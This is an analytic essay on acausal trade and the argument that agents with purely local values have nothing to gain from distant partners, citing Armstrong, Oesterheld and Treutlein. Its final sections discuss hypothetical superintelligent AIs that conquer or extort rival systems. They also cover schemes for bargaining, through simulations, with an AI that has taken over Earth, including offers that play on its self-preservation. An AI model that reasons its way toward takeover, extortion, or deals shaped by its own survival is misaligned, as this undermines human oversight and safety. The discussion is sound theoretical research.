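# Acausal trade and purely local values: the objection that some agents have nothing to trade

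## What acausal trade is, and why purely local values leave nothing to gain

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who have no causal contact, so they can't exchange messages or goods or ever learn what the other did. Each still benefits the other because it expects the other to do the same. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of rational choice, and in particular from the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Writers have applied the idea to civilizations too far apart to ever meet, to the inhabitants of other universes, and to advanced AI systems that can simulate each other's reasoning.

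A partner who cannot send an agent anything can still do something the agent wants, provided the agent cares what happens where the partner is. One objection to acausal trade is that some agents may have purely local values, meaning that their utility function depends only on what happens in their own region. A utility function gives each possible state of the world a number, higher for states the agent prefers. Since nothing that happens elsewhere changes how well an agent with purely local values fares by those values, it has nothing to gain from a distant partner and no reason to give anything up for one. The objection has no canonical text, but its main premise appears openly in work by supporters of this kind of cooperation.

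### Agents in separate rooms

*Acausal trade* (Armstrong, 2017) models the traders as agents in N separate rooms. The agent in room i exists with some probability pᵢ and tries to maximize a utility function uᵢ. It can act only in its own room, where it may accept a lower uᵢ to raise the utility uⱼ of an agent in another room. The agents never meet and cannot be sure that the others exist. They may not know how many rooms there are, and they may have only a rough idea of what the others want.

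Armstrong keeps N finite because it is unclear how to rank outcomes in an infinite universe. He counts a deal as fair if it gives both parties the same benefit, each by its own measure, which sidesteps the problem of bargaining. The model also rules out obligations to the agent one might have been, so an agent that maximizes uᵢ has no obligation to promote uⱼ just because it could have turned out to maximize uⱼ.

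In this model, an agent's utility can depend on the state of the whole world, including every room. An agent in room 4 can raise the utility of an agent in room 1 only because the agent in room 1 cares about something in room 4. If the agent in room 1 cared only about its own room, it would have no one to trade with, even with the same rooms and probabilities.

### Which decision theories permit the trade

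Suppose the agent in room 1 does care about room 4. Whether it should give anything up still depends on how it makes decisions. Under causal decision theory, an agent ranks its options by what they bring about. A gift in one room cannot bring about a gift in another, so the agent would lose resources by giving and gain nothing, and it keeps them. Under evidential decision theory, an agent ranks its options by how well it should expect things to go, given that it takes them. If the other agent reasons similarly, giving is evidence that the other gives too, which is a reason to give. Under functional decision theory, an agent treats its choice as the output of a decision procedure. If the other agent runs the same procedure, or predicts it accurately, that output determines what happens in both rooms. Acausal influence is a convenient name for the link, evidential or logical, between one agent's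 choice and the choice of another agent that it cannot causally affect.

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) illustrates the reasoning with a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and must answer C or D without talking to one another. Each C gives every other player $2, and each D gives its sender $5. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by sending D. But each player gets $38 if all twenty send C and only $5 if they all send D. A player who believes that the other nineteen think as she does can expect them to match her answer, which makes C the better choice.

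Every player in this game cares only about her own bank balance, and cooperation still pays because the other players' choices add dollars to it. No dollars can pass between causally separate regions. Oesterheld therefore says that the game and a very large universe share a structure if agents care about each other's decisions in faraway parts of that universe. The objection from local values is that some agents don't meet this condition.

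Oesterheld's proposal is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). It advises an agent to help other value systems when this sacrifices little of what the agent values, because helping them is evidence that similar agents far away help the agent's own. Lukas Gloor's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, a summary of the proposal for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, distinguishes ECL from acausal trade. On Gloor's account, parties to an acausal trade simulate one another to make sure that their cooperation will be returned, whereas in ECL an agent's own decision already serves as the prediction of what similar agents decide. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, sees no difference in principle, since in both cases an agent has to work out what another decision process would output while that process is attempting the same. The objection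 applies to both mechanisms because it concerns what the other agent's choice is worth to an agent, however the two choices are connected.

### One example, counted two ways

Two agents sit in separate rooms. Each has materials to make either one item of the kind it likes (keeping) or three items of the kind the other likes (giving). The table shows how many items of the kind it likes an agent ends up with, first if it counts items in both rooms and then if it counts only those in its own room.

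| The agent | The other agent | Liked items in both rooms | Liked items in its own room |
|---|---|---|---|
| gives | gives | 3 | 0 |
| gives | keeps | 0 | 0 |
| keeps | gives | 4 | 1 |
| keeps | keeps | 1 | 1 |

An agent that counts both rooms faces a prisoner's dilemma. Keeping yields one more item than giving whatever the other agent does, but both agents giving yields three items and both keeping yields only one. Let p be the probability that the other agent gives if this one gives, and q the probability that the other gives if this one keeps. The expected value of giving is then 3p and that of keeping is 1 + 3q, so giving is better when p exceeds q by more than one third. A causal decision theorist sets p equal to q, because nothing done in one room affects the other, and therefore keeps. An evidential decision theorist who believes the other agent is a near copy may set p close to 1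 and q close to 0, and would then give.

An agent that counts only its own room gets 0 from giving and 1 from keeping, whatever the values of p and q. Even if the other agent were a perfect copy, certain to mirror every move, giving would leave the local agent with nothing it values in its own room and three items next door that it does not value.

### The general argument

The example generalizes to any number of agents and any payoffs. Let there be n agents, and let aⱼ stand for what agent j does in its own region. Oesterheld says that a utility function decomposes additively when it has the form

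uᵢ(a₁, …, aₙ) = uᵢ₁(a₁) + uᵢ₂(a₂) + … + uᵢₙ(aₙ).

Each term uᵢⱼ(aⱼ) is what agent j's action contributes to agent i's utility. Assuming that these contributions add up independently would be very restrictive for agents on Earth, because the effect of one person's action often depends on what others do. The assumption is more natural when agents' actions cannot interfere with each other, although it leaves out some values, such as concern for average welfare across the universe.

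If agent i has purely local values, then for every other agent j the term uᵢⱼ(aⱼ) has the same value whatever j does. Write Cᵢ for the sum of those constants, and the formula shrinks to

uᵢ(a₁, …, aₙ) = uᵢᵢ(aᵢ) + Cᵢ.

An agent using evidential decision theory compares two options, x and y, by their expected utilities conditional on choosing each, which are uᵢᵢ(x) + Cᵢ and uᵢᵢ(y) + Cᵢ. The constant Cᵢ cancels, so the agent only has to compare uᵢᵢ(x) with uᵢᵢ(y). The probability that others give, given that this agent gives, doesn't affect the comparison. Causal, evidential and functional decision theory disagree about exactly that sort of probability, so here they all recommend the option with the largest uᵢᵢ.

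Most doubts about acausal trade are about its decision theory. The objection from local values is unusual because it requires no position on that dispute, which remains open. Many philosophers side with the causal view. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30 percent of philosophers gave the causal answer to Newcomb's problem, the standard test case, and about 20 percent gave the rival answer.

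The argument doesn't require the additive form either. If an agent's utility depends only on its own region, and no other agent's actions affect that region, then its utility depends only on its own action. The decomposition is still useful because it shows which terms would have to vary before a trade could begin.

Oesterheld calls the components uᵢⱼ "local utility functions" because each depends on the action of one agent in one place. A utility function made entirely of these components need not express purely local values. For example, a total utilitarian has such a utility function but adds up welfare everywhere in the universe, which is the opposite of valuing only what happens locally.

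Having more potential partners usually strengthens the case for cooperation, but not for an agent with purely local values. Treutlein sorts agents into types according to their values and circumstances, and writes an agent's expected utility as the sum of what it produces for itself and (n − 1) times what it expects a typical other agent to provide. As n grows, the second part far outweighs the first, which is a large part of why some altruists take ECL seriously. In one of Treutlein's examples, an agent can produce either 2 units of value for each of two types or 3 units for its own type and none for the other. With two players, each type being equally likely, cooperating yields at best 4 and defecting 4.5, so nobody cooperates. With about ten players, universal cooperation yields 22 and universal defection 18. But if one of these agents has purely local values, it gets 2 for cooperating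 and 3 for defecting, plus the same constant either way, so defecting is better whether there are ten other players or ten billion.

Treutlein's condition for gains from trade supports the same conclusion. A compromise benefits an agent if it gains more from other agents' participation than it gives up through its own. An agent with purely local values gains nothing from their participation, and the action it would have taken anyway was already the best one available locally. At most it can break even by granting favors that require no sacrifice, but its values give it no reason to grant them. Treutlein says when setting up the model that players who cannot receive gains from trade have no reason to participate.

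A different argument reaches a similar formula. *Universes can specialize* argues that each universe should make the goods it is relatively best at making for traders everywhere. In the comments, one reader objects that nothing done here can change the reward to expect from other universes, so any sacrifice is a pure loss. This reader treats the outside terms as fixed because of a view about how choices are connected, and is right if choices are independent. Treutlein proves that when agents' choices do not correlate and their utilities decompose additively, each agent in equilibrium pursues its own values in its own universe. The post's author replies that an agent can simulate other universes and cooperate with those who cooperate, so the output of its decision procedure fixes both what it does and what good predictors expect of it. That is a fair answer to an argument from independence,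 but it does not answer an argument from local values, where the outside terms stay fixed even under perfect prediction.

### A supplier nobody can pay

Trade with an agent that has purely local values fails because only the other side could gain from it. The local agent may be able to make what others want, and it may have the resources they lack. In the two-room example, suppose one agent has local values and the other counts items everywhere. If the local agent gave, the second agent would have three more items to count. But the second agent can offer nothing in return, because whatever it makes in its own room is worth nothing to the local agent. Both therefore keep, and the second agent ends with one item.

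An agent with purely local values has nothing to gain from indirect trade either. Oesterheld stresses that under ECL, an agent should help even those who cannot help it, because its choice may correlate with the choices of others who can. For example, three agents might cooperate in a ring, with A helping B, B helping C and C helping A. But if A has purely local values, C can do nothing that A would count as help, and adding more agents to the ring doesn't change this.

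Oesterheld treats ignorance of other regions of the universe as a much smaller barrier to cooperation than indifference to them. An agent that has never heard of other regions cannot help anyone there, but others can still benefit it if it would want things to go well in them. Agents who care almost exclusively about their own part of the universe, whether out of egoism or because the rest seems too absurd to take into account, are "very difficult or impossible to benefit" from elsewhere, which prevents cooperation with them.

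We may also be unable to affect what an agent values even if its values aren't local. Oesterheld imagines a species called the Namuhs, whose bodies require slightly different laws of physics and who care only about other Namuhs, excluding simulated ones. They might care about every Namuh, however distant. But no one in our part of the universe can make a Namuh, so the term in their utility function that covers our actions is a constant, and we are as useless to them as we would be to an agent with local values. The constant term prevents trade in both cases, and purely local values make it constant for every possible partner.

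Proponents of acausal cooperation acknowledge that it requires agents to care about what happens elsewhere. Gloor's CLR post calls such moral concern "one requirement" of the idea. Oesterheld includes it among five preconditions: participants must care about states of the world, care about them in places where other cooperators may live, have values that others can work out, have others able to serve those values, and all be better off when they serve each other's values. A reader of *Universes can specialize* objected that trade on Earth depends on moving goods, and asked what use there could be in goods made in another universe that nobody can send here. The author agreed that "the basic case depends on caring about different universes."

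The disagreement between this objection and the literature it addresses is narrower than it first appears, because both sides accept that an agent with no concern for distant outcomes has nothing to gain from distant partners. They can still differ over how many agents lack that concern, and over whether the claim holds outside the simple setting where it is easy to prove.

### Four assumptions behind the proof

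The setting makes four simplifying assumptions, the first of which is that neither party can ever reach the other. In *"Fully" acausal trade*, Armstrong (2019) distinguishes a deal with a copy in the next room, which the agent may interact with afterwards, from a deal with a copy in another universe, which it never will. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on the post, proposed the name "pre-causal acausal trade" for deals that come before contact, but thought both kinds of deal involved the same underlying phenomenon. The two cases are very different for an agent with local values, because if contact will come, the partner's goods may one day reach it, and it has an ordinary reason to bargain for them.

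The agent must also know where it is. The proof uses one term, uᵢᵢ, for the contribution made in the agent's own region. An agent that cannot tell which region it occupies, perhaps because it may be in someone else's simulation, cannot identify that term with confidence, and what others do may affect the outcomes it cares about.

The proof also assumes that the agent consults its values after learning that it exists and which agent it is. In the room model, this follows from Armstrong's rule that an agent has no obligations to the agent it might have been. Armstrong warns that changing this rule "could radically alter the nature of acausal trade". Some writers imagine a pre-existence deal, which all possible agents make as if none yet knew which of them would exist. A party to such a deal would reason as if no region were yet its own.

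The last assumption is that the agent's values are purely local. If an agent gives even slight weight to distant outcomes, its terms uᵢⱼ vary with what others do, and the cancellation fails. The argument does not depend in the same way on whether the utility function is bounded, since a bounded function may be local or universe-wide.

### Whether people care about what they cannot reach

People evidently care about beings they will never meet and whose existence they cannot confirm, which gives defenders of acausal trade an answer to the related doubt about whether any agent could. People are troubled by suffering in countries they know almost nothing about, and they wish that people who died centuries ago had suffered less. A report that vandals smashed an ancient artifact can upset a reader who has also seen reports that the artifact never existed. Readers even grow attached to characters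 in novels.

The objection from local values is that an agent without such concern has nothing to gain from acausal trade. Pointing to agents who have the concern doesn't answer this, however many there are. It is a good answer to the claim that such concern is impossible, because a single sincere case refutes that claim, but the objection doesn't make it.

Some of the examples are also weaker than they look. Distress at a news report is an event in the reader's own head, and Oesterheld's first precondition is that an agent care about states of the world, not only about its own mental states. A reader who would be just as content never to have heard of the artifact wants peace of mind, a local good that no distant partner can provide. Acausal trade requires the kind of value held by someone who would give something up to keep the artifact safe, knowing that no news of it would ever come.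 Attachment to a fictional character could be either kind of value, but it is probably local more often than not.

How people spend their money suggests that most of them care somewhat about distant things but clearly prefer what is near. Oesterheld points out that most people in rich countries would save a child from drowning in a nearby pond, yet give relatively little to charity, and that those who do give usually favor local causes even where the same money would do more good abroad. But news and goods can travel between these places, so this behavior is uncertain evidence of how much people care about regions they can never contact. People who have considered such regions directly disagree a good deal. *Universes can specialize* says its author cares "a bunch" about goods in other universes and expects many others to do so, while one of the post's readers would take "little satisfaction"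 in thinking about things beyond any possible contact.

Better reasoning would not necessarily change that reader's mind. Oesterheld argues that values and decision theory are independent in principle, since a decision theory only specifies how an agent should pursue whatever goals it has. This helps the case for ECL, because it implies that agents with many different values may reason alike and so correlate with one another. It also implies that an agent can understand acausal trade completely, accept the decision theory behind it, and decline to take part without making any mistake.

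## How the form of a utility function changes what can be traded

An agent's gains from acausal trade depend on how much distant partners can do for it and how many resources that takes. Both vary with the form of the agent's utility function, and purely local values are at one end of the range. Armstrong surveys these differences in a later post of the *Acausal trade* series. Armstrong does not discuss agents that care only about their own region, but some of the goals in the survey come close, and one of them is impossible for a distant partner to serve.

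### Goals that are easy to serve

Armstrong's ideal trade is between an agent that likes staples and an agent that likes green objects. Both make green staples. Each gets what it wants from the other's room and gives up almost nothing, since coloring a staple hardly reduces the number of staples. Armstrong calls such goals independent. Two goals can each be independent of a third without being independent of each other. For example, staples can be blue as easily as green, but the same surface can't be both colors.

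Oesterheld describes the opposite case, in which two agents care about the whole multiverse but have nothing to gain from a deal. A queen in one universe wants only paperclips, a king in another wants only staples, and each has a hundred tons of steel. For every ton the queen makes into staples, she loses as many paperclips as she could gain from a ton of the king's steel. If each ruler also becomes more efficient by making more of one product, they do best by specializing in their own. Oesterheld expects such cases to be rare, because most resources suit one goal better than another and many goals are compatible.

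Agents whose goals compete for resources can still gain from trade if returns diminish. In an example that Treutlein adapts from Armstrong, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Each unit that either of them spends on Alice's goal gives her one unit of utility. Bob's goal gets harder to advance in a region the more someone has already done for it there, and producing x units of utility for him in a region takes x²/2 units of the resource. If both serve only themselves, Alice gets 10 units of utility and Bob gets √10, or about 3.2. If instead Alice spends 2 units on Bob, while Bob spends 3 on Alice and 2 on himself, Alice gets 8 + 3 = 11 and Bob gets 2 + 2 = 4. Bob gains because Alice's 2 units give him 2 units of utility, while the 3 units he gave up were adding only about 1.2. If he valued only what happens in his own region, he would lose that 1.2 and gain nothing from Alice's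 spending.

Treutlein argues that trade can help whenever two agents differ in how much of one utility they must give up to produce more of the other. An agent that has so far pursued only its own goals can often do a first small favor while giving up almost nothing. Treutlein credits this idea to the economist Robin Hanson, who called it "marginal charity." If the sacrifice then rises steeply with further favors, very little trade takes place.

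Popular goals attract more trade because more agents offer something in return for serving them. Simple goals also have an advantage. Agents that cannot communicate have to deduce what their partners want, and Armstrong expects simple preferences to come up often even among agents that start from different assumptions. CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* similarly contrasts versions of utilitarianism, which many civilizations presumably know and understand, with parochial value systems, which few do. Purely local values may be both popular and simple. A distant partner could easily guess the goal "as many paperclips as possible in my own region", but that wouldn't help the partner serve it.

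### Goals that no distant partner can serve

A utility function can be easy to state and mention no particular place, yet still be impossible to increase through acausal trade. Armstrong imagines one that counts the named nodes in a network where every node stores the name of every other. Suppose the agent's network has 1,000 nodes. A neighbor could raise the count to 1,500 through causal trade, by selling the agent 500 more nodes, connecting them and exchanging the names. A distant partner in an acausal trade could build 500 nodes just as easily, but the count would stay at 1,000 because neither group of nodes would have the other's names.

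This agent wants connection, which requires contact, but it need not be selfish or indifferent to distant places as such. In a trade, its utility function behaves like a purely local one because the term for any unreachable partner's actions is constant. If the agent instead wanted the largest such network to exist anywhere, whether or not the network was its own, a richer partner could help by building one with 2,000 nodes, although a partner that built only 900 would still add nothing.

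Oesterheld gives a milder example of a civilization of mathematicians who value new and interesting results wherever in the multiverse someone finds them. Rediscovering a result that one of them already knows adds no value. A distant partner could help by proving something they have not, but the partner doesn't know what they have already proved, and they are good enough that they would probably reach most of its results without help. The partner's actions do affect their utility, but only slightly and unpredictably.

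CLR calls this difference between value systems "benefitability" and suggests giving more weight in the compromise to those that are hard to benefit. The method, called variance normalization, rescales each value system by how much is commonly at stake for it, so that cooperators don't pass up a rare chance to help. Treutlein argues against this method because it can leave some participants worse off than no compromise would. Rescaling also can't bring in an agent with purely local values, because it has nothing at stake in other agents' choices, and rescaling zero still gives zero.

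### Total and average utility

A total utilitarian is especially easy to trade with, since anyone who makes more of what it values has helped it. Armstrong calls utility functions that value an average "almost un-tradable." Suppose a universe has 1,000 people, each with a welfare of 10, and a distant partner offers to create another 1,000, each with a welfare of 8. This would add 8,000 to total welfare but lower average welfare from 10 to 9. An agent that values the average would offer the partner something in return for not doing it.

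An agent that values average utility does not have local values. It objects to new people who would lower the average, however far away they are, because it counts them. Trading with it is hard because the value of a gift depends on how everyone else in the universe is doing, which the giver may not know. This dependence is also why average utility cannot be written as a sum of independent parts.

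The difficulty may be smaller in a very large universe. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) shows that when our choices leave a large enough background population unaffected, average utilitarianism converges in its implications with critical-level utilitarianism, which adds up the amounts by which people's welfare exceeds a fixed level. The reason is that adding m people with average welfare v to N people with average welfare A changes the average by m(v − A)/(N + m). When N is much larger than m, this is close to m(v − A)/N, so each new person contributes about (v − A)/N, almost regardless of what other agents do.

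A partner with a good estimate of A can therefore help by creating people with welfare above A. Dividing by N makes each contribution tiny, but it shrinks the agent's own contributions equally, so the terms of trade stay the same. Tarsney and Thomas argue that real background populations may be large enough for such results to matter in practice. For acausal trade, the background would have to be large compared with all the people the cooperating agents affect together, which is a stronger requirement if cooperators are common.

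### Goals that others can set back

Armstrong says that a utility function has a negative side if someone's actions in a causally disconnected place can lower it. Average welfare has one, as does the goal of minimizing the green in the universe. An agent with that goal is directly opposed to one that wants more green, so each would prefer a partner that does nothing to one that pursues a mix of both goals. Agents opposed in this way may get only restraint from others, such as a promise not to paint anything.

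A negative side also makes an agent vulnerable to extortion, because a stranger can threaten to make matters worse. Agents without one can still get a bad bargain, but such threats don't work on them. Purely local values, as Armstrong defines them, have no negative side. An agent that holds them has nothing to gain from trading with partners that are truly out of reach, but it is also safe from their threats.

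### The double decrease

Many of these obstacles only partly reduce a partner's usefulness. Armstrong's case of two agents in mirror-image situations who split the gains equally illustrates how the volume of trade responds. Each agent can at first raise the other's utility by giving up little of its own, but it gives up more with each further unit. After an agent has provided x units, providing more lowers its own utility at a rate of x per unit, so providing g units lowers it by g²/2 in total.

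If both agents certainly exist, every extra unit that one gives comes with an extra unit from the other. Giving more is worthwhile until the marginal loss of utility from giving reaches 1. Each agent gives 1 unit, losing 1/2 in utility, and gains 1 from the unit it receives, for a net gain of 1/2.

Now suppose each agent thinks the other exists with probability q. Each extra unit an agent gives brings back only q units in expectation, so it stops when its marginal cost reaches q, having given q units at a total cost of q²/2. The partner exists with probability q and provides q units if it does, so the expected return is q² and the expected gain is q² − q²/2 = q²/2. Halving q cuts the gain to a quarter. Armstrong calls this the double decrease, because a less probable partner is less likely to deliver anything and also delivers less if it exists, since it has the same doubts.

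How fast trade declines as partners become less likely depends on how returns diminish. Treutlein models two types of agent, each of which can spend resources on either type's goals. When utility grows with the square root of resources, the decline is roughly quadratic, as in Armstrong's case. Treutlein's formulas imply that agents gain about 41 percent over what they could achieve alone if they think half of all others belong to the other type, but only about 5 percent if they think a quarter do. When utility grows with the logarithm of resources and resources are vast (a billion units in Treutlein's example), the same change in beliefs reduces the gain only from about 93 percent to about 30 percent. Trade continues even with unlikely partners in this case because the first resources spent on any goal are worth so much.

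### Partial concern for distant places

Even a partner that certainly exists can be worth little to an agent that cares little about what happens where the partner is. To cover this case, this report adds a variable to Armstrong's model, the weight w that both agents give to benefits in the other room. At w = 1, the agents value a benefit there as much as one in their own room, and at w = 0, they have purely local values.

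The expected return on an extra unit given is now qw, so each agent gives qw units, which lowers its utility by (qw)²/2. With probability q it receives qw units, each worth w to it, for an expected value of (qw)². Its expected gain is the difference, (qw)²/2.

| Probability that the partner exists (q) | Weight on distant benefits (w) | Units each agent gives | Expected gain for each |
|---|---|---|---|
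| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | about 0.031 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this model, caring half as much about distant benefits has the same effect as thinking the partner half as likely to exist. Treutlein observes something similar about ECL, where it makes no difference whether a type of agent can do little for others or others think it is unlikely. An agent with purely local values is in the same position as one certain it has no partners.

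An agent that cares only slightly about distant places can also have little interest in trade. At w = 0.1, with a partner that certainly exists, the gain is 0.005, a hundredth of what it would be at full weight. A hundred such partners, served separately, would bring the total back to 0.5. Large numbers of partners can therefore make up for weak concern about distant places, but if w = 0, the gain is zero however many partners there are.

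If only one of the two agents has purely local values, neither gives anything, as in the earlier two-room example.

### Local agents in a larger network

Agents with purely local values also reduce what others can gain from trade, especially when others can't identify them. Suppose an agent has ten possible partners and serves each separately, at the costs in Armstrong's example. If all ten exist and count distant benefits fully, the agent gains 10 × 1/2 = 5.

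Now suppose that only six of the ten partners trade and the other four have purely local values. If the agent knows which six will trade, it deals with them as before and gains 3 instead of 5. Its gain falls by 40 percent, in proportion to the number of partners it lost.

If the agent knows only that each of the ten has a 0.6 chance of being a trader, it gives each of them 0.6 units, and its expected gain is 10 × 0.6²/2 = 1.8. Part of the further loss comes from gifts to agents that do not value them. Each gift reduces the agent's gain by 0.18, so it loses 0.72 on average to four such agents. The rest arises because the six traders have the same doubts and also give only 0.6 units each, so each successful exchange yields 0.42 rather than 0.5.

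Losing known partners can also reduce an agent's gains more than proportionally when one action benefits many partners at once, as making a green staple benefits both those who like staples and those who like green. In the extreme case, each gift raises every partner's utility by the full amount, and an agent keeps giving until the utility it gives up for one more unit equals the number of traders who benefit. Dropping from ten trading partners to six then reduces its gain from 10²/2 = 50 to 6²/2 = 18.

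Some agents may join a network only if they expect to gain from the agents in it, and in *Acausal trade* Armstrong expects this to worsen the double decrease. Such agents refuse any compromise that would leave them worse off than no trade, including some they might otherwise have accepted. Under a pre-existence deal, there would be no double decrease. Two equally likely agents would weigh each other's utilities equally however small q was, so each would give a full unit. But an agent that already exists would give up 1/2 for an expected return of q, so it would lose by honoring the deal whenever q was below 1/2.

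Armstrong also points out that an unusual agent may fail to trade, regardless of what it values, because distant agents can only estimate statistically which agents exist and cannot learn that this particular one does. They will offer it little, and it has little reason to offer them anything, since its choice hardly affects how they treat the more common agents around it.

### Bounded utility functions and local ones

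An agent with a bounded utility function, which has a highest possible value, can have enough of something. This property is easy to confuse with caring only about one's own region, but an agent can have either one without the other.

Bob's returns diminished separately in each region, so he placed a high value on what Alice did in hers. Returns can also diminish with the total across the universe, so that a contribution is worth less the more others have already made. Armstrong's example is a utility function that counts unique, flourishing humans and so discounts identical copies, which are likely to appear if the number of humans gets very large.

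Such an agent also responds differently to uncertainty about how many partners there are. Armstrong compares one agent that certainly serves a goal with a 1/Ω chance that Ω agents serve it, where Ω is large. The two are equally good under a total utility function, which counts items without limit. If Ω is 1,000 and each agent makes one item, the 1-in-1,000 chance has a value of 1,000/1,000 = 1, the same as one certain item. Under a utility function capped at ten items, one certain item still has a value of 1, but the chance has a value of only 10/1,000 = 0.01. An agent with the capped function therefore has much less reason to risk anything on the possibility that its partners are very numerous.

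An agent that wants only ten of some item can still trade. If it counts items everywhere and expects only four to exist without a deal, it has reason to trade for up to six more, wherever its partners make them. In a large universe, it may be satisfied without a deal, because ten items probably exist somewhere already.

An agent with local values may have no limit on how much it wants. If it wants as many items as possible in its own room, it will never have enough, yet it will never give a distant partner anything in exchange for one. If it wants only ten, it can make them alone and have resources left over. It could then make things for others without giving up anything it values, but there would still be nothing it wanted from them in return. An agent that wants ten items anywhere in the universe also wants nothing more once ten exist, but until then a distant partner could make any of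 the ten as its side of a trade.

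## When an agent with local values might still have a reason to deal

An agent with purely local values gains nothing from a partner if the partner is permanently out of reach, the agent knows its own location, and the agent already exists when it considers the deal. If any of these conditions fails, the agent may have a reason to give something up for someone else. Whether the result is still acausal trade depends on which condition fails.

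### Partners who may arrive later

Suppose superintelligent AIs arise in two star systems a thousand light years apart, and each cares only about its own system. Neither knows how strong the other is, but the stronger will eventually be able to seize the other's system. An undisturbed system is worth 100 to its owner, and plunder from the other system would add 20. If each AI has an even chance of being the stronger and both intend conquest, each has an expected utility of (120 + 0)/2 = 60. If both would leave a weaker neighbor alone, each gets 100 for certain. This deal suits purely local values because it protects the one place each AI cares about.

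The two star systems come from Scott Alexander's short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017). An AI called 9-tsiak wakes up and concludes that it is almost certainly not the first superintelligence in the universe, and that an older one will destroy it. It can't contact the older AI, so it simulates one and bargains with the simulation. The simulated AI replies that when it wakes, it too will doubt that it is the oldest and will negotiate its own surrender. They settle on a rule that when any two such AIs meet, either both adopt an average of their values or the stronger leaves the weaker its own star system. An agent with purely local values would prefer to keep its own system.

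Armstrong calls this story the only major detailed example of acausal trade he knows, but says it isn't really acausal, because the AI is using similar reasoning to estimate how others will treat it in future causal interactions. The terms also depend on force, as they do in ordinary negotiations. Luke Perrin, commenting on the story, suggests that if a weak AI could ruin 99 percent of a strong one's systems, the two might divide everything equally. If attacking is hard, the strong one can probably extort resources instead.

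The deal still involves some acausal reasoning, although its benefit arrives by causal means. An AI that already knows it is the stronger one has nothing to gain locally from restraint, unless it fears someone even stronger. The deal therefore requires each AI to commit while it is unsure which is stronger, or to stick later to the policy it would have chosen while unsure.

Armstrong separates "fully" acausal trade from deals that come before contact partly because a method he had devised for preventing acausal trade works on a partner in the next universe but fails on one in the next room. *Acausal trade barriers* illustrates the method with two AIs, Clippy, which values paperclips, and Stapley, which values staples. Each can make either ten of the item the other values or one of the item it values itself. They are identical apart from their goals and locations, so they expect to choose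 alike, and both cooperate.

Armstrong then changes what they count. An event X, which is almost certain to happen, switches Clippy on. If p is the number of paperclips, Clippy's new utility function is

p′ = p − E(p | not X),

the number of paperclips minus the number to expect if Clippy had never been switched on. Stapley can't observe X and would have made its ten paperclips anyway, so when both cooperate, p′ = 10 − 10 = 0. When both defect, Clippy makes one paperclip that would not otherwise exist, so p′ = 1 − 0 = 1. With a matching change to Stapley's utility function, both defect.

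Clippy still counts paperclips everywhere, but it now behaves as if it had purely local values, because the formula subtracts the paperclips Stapley would have made anyway. A partner in the next room could presumably check whether Clippy was ever switched on and deliver the paperclips only if it was. E(p | not X) would then be 0, and cooperation would again be worth 10.

### Agents that may be in a simulation

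An agent that may be inside a simulation has a partner who might be able to affect its surroundings. Suppose it sees a 1 percent chance that someone is simulating it and will add 200 units to its surroundings if it gives up 1 unit now. The expected return is 0.01 × 200 = 2 units, for a net gain of 1. The agent can be indifferent to distant places, since the reward would arrive where it is. It can also follow causal decision theory, because giving up the unit would cause the reward. Tom Davidson makes this point about causal decision theory in a discussion of *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, and counts such deals as a form of acausal trade.

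Several writers have proposed using simulations to make offers to AIs. Rolf Nelson suggested a version on a mailing list in 2007, and Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* tells the AI that it is probably in a simulation testing its benevolence. Matolcsi (2024) works out a more detailed scheme in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. If humanity succeeds in building AI that shares its values, it should later simulate many societies on the verge of building advanced AI. Some of the simulated AIs will take over their worlds. Such an AI gets ten planets outside the simulation if it leaves the humans alive and, before it is clever enough to test whether its world is real, commits to never harming them, while an AI that refuses can expect at best a server to run on.

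An AI that has taken over the real Earth can't tell that it isn't in one of these simulations. Let s be the probability it assigns to being in one. If it spares humanity, it gains ten planets with probability s and loses one with probability 1 − s. If it values each planet equally, it should spare humanity when 10s exceeds 1 − s, that is, when s is greater than 1/11, or about 9 percent.

Matolcsi thinks humanity could get far more from an AI that cares only about its own survival or its reward signal than from one that cares about planets wherever they are, since one more planet is of little use to it and being shut down would be a disaster. In this version of the deal, a simulated AI that harms the humans has at most a 25 percent chance of survival. One that merely spares them has a 50 percent chance, and one that hands power to a successor sharing human values, with a guarantee of its own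 protection, is certain to survive. An AI that thinks it has a 50 percent chance of being in such a simulation therefore gains at least 12.5 percentage points of survival by sparing humanity, and another 25 by handing over power, less any risk that the successor fails to protect it. So even if no one could offer an agent anything it values in another universe, it may be one of the easiest agents to trade with for anyone who might be simulating it.

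Matolcsi regards the scheme as basically the same as acausal trade between worlds where humanity keeps control and worlds where an AI takes over. For an AI that values paperclips in every world, the choice of description may make little difference. Habryka, commenting on Matolcsi's post, calls the simulations "mostly a distraction" and would have the two sides coordinate by predicting each other. But the choice matters for an AI with purely local values. Such an AI doesn't care what happens in the other world, so it has no reason to accept a deal that rewards it there. To have a reason to deal, it must think that it might itself be the one the simulators will reward.

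Only the human side of this exchange needs values that extend beyond its own world, because the simulators give up planets to save people they can't reach. A simulated AI gets an ordinary reward from whoever controls its surroundings, while an AI that spares the real Earth gets nothing. In the two-room example, simulations would make the local supplier unsure whether it is the supplier in the room or a simulated copy that someone will reward, but they wouldn't provide a way to reward the supplier in the room.

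The scheme fails if the agent gives simulated surroundings no weight. Under the earlier offer of 200 units for 1, if such an agent is in a simulation, it cares about neither the unit it gives up nor the 200 it receives. If its world is real, it loses 1 unit. With a 99 percent chance that its world is real, it expects to lose 0.99 units by accepting. A higher probability of a simulation shrinks this loss but never turns it into a gain.

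Rewarding the agent with planets outside the simulation, as Matolcsi proposes, solves this only if the agent would count those planets as part of its own region once it got there. If it cares only about the Earth where it woke up, they are worth nothing to it. The same indifference protects an agent from some threats. One reader of Alexander's story says that a threat to torture a simulated copy doesn't influence a person who doesn't care what happens to the copy. The threat could still trouble someone who cares about their own experiences and isn't sure they aren't the copy.

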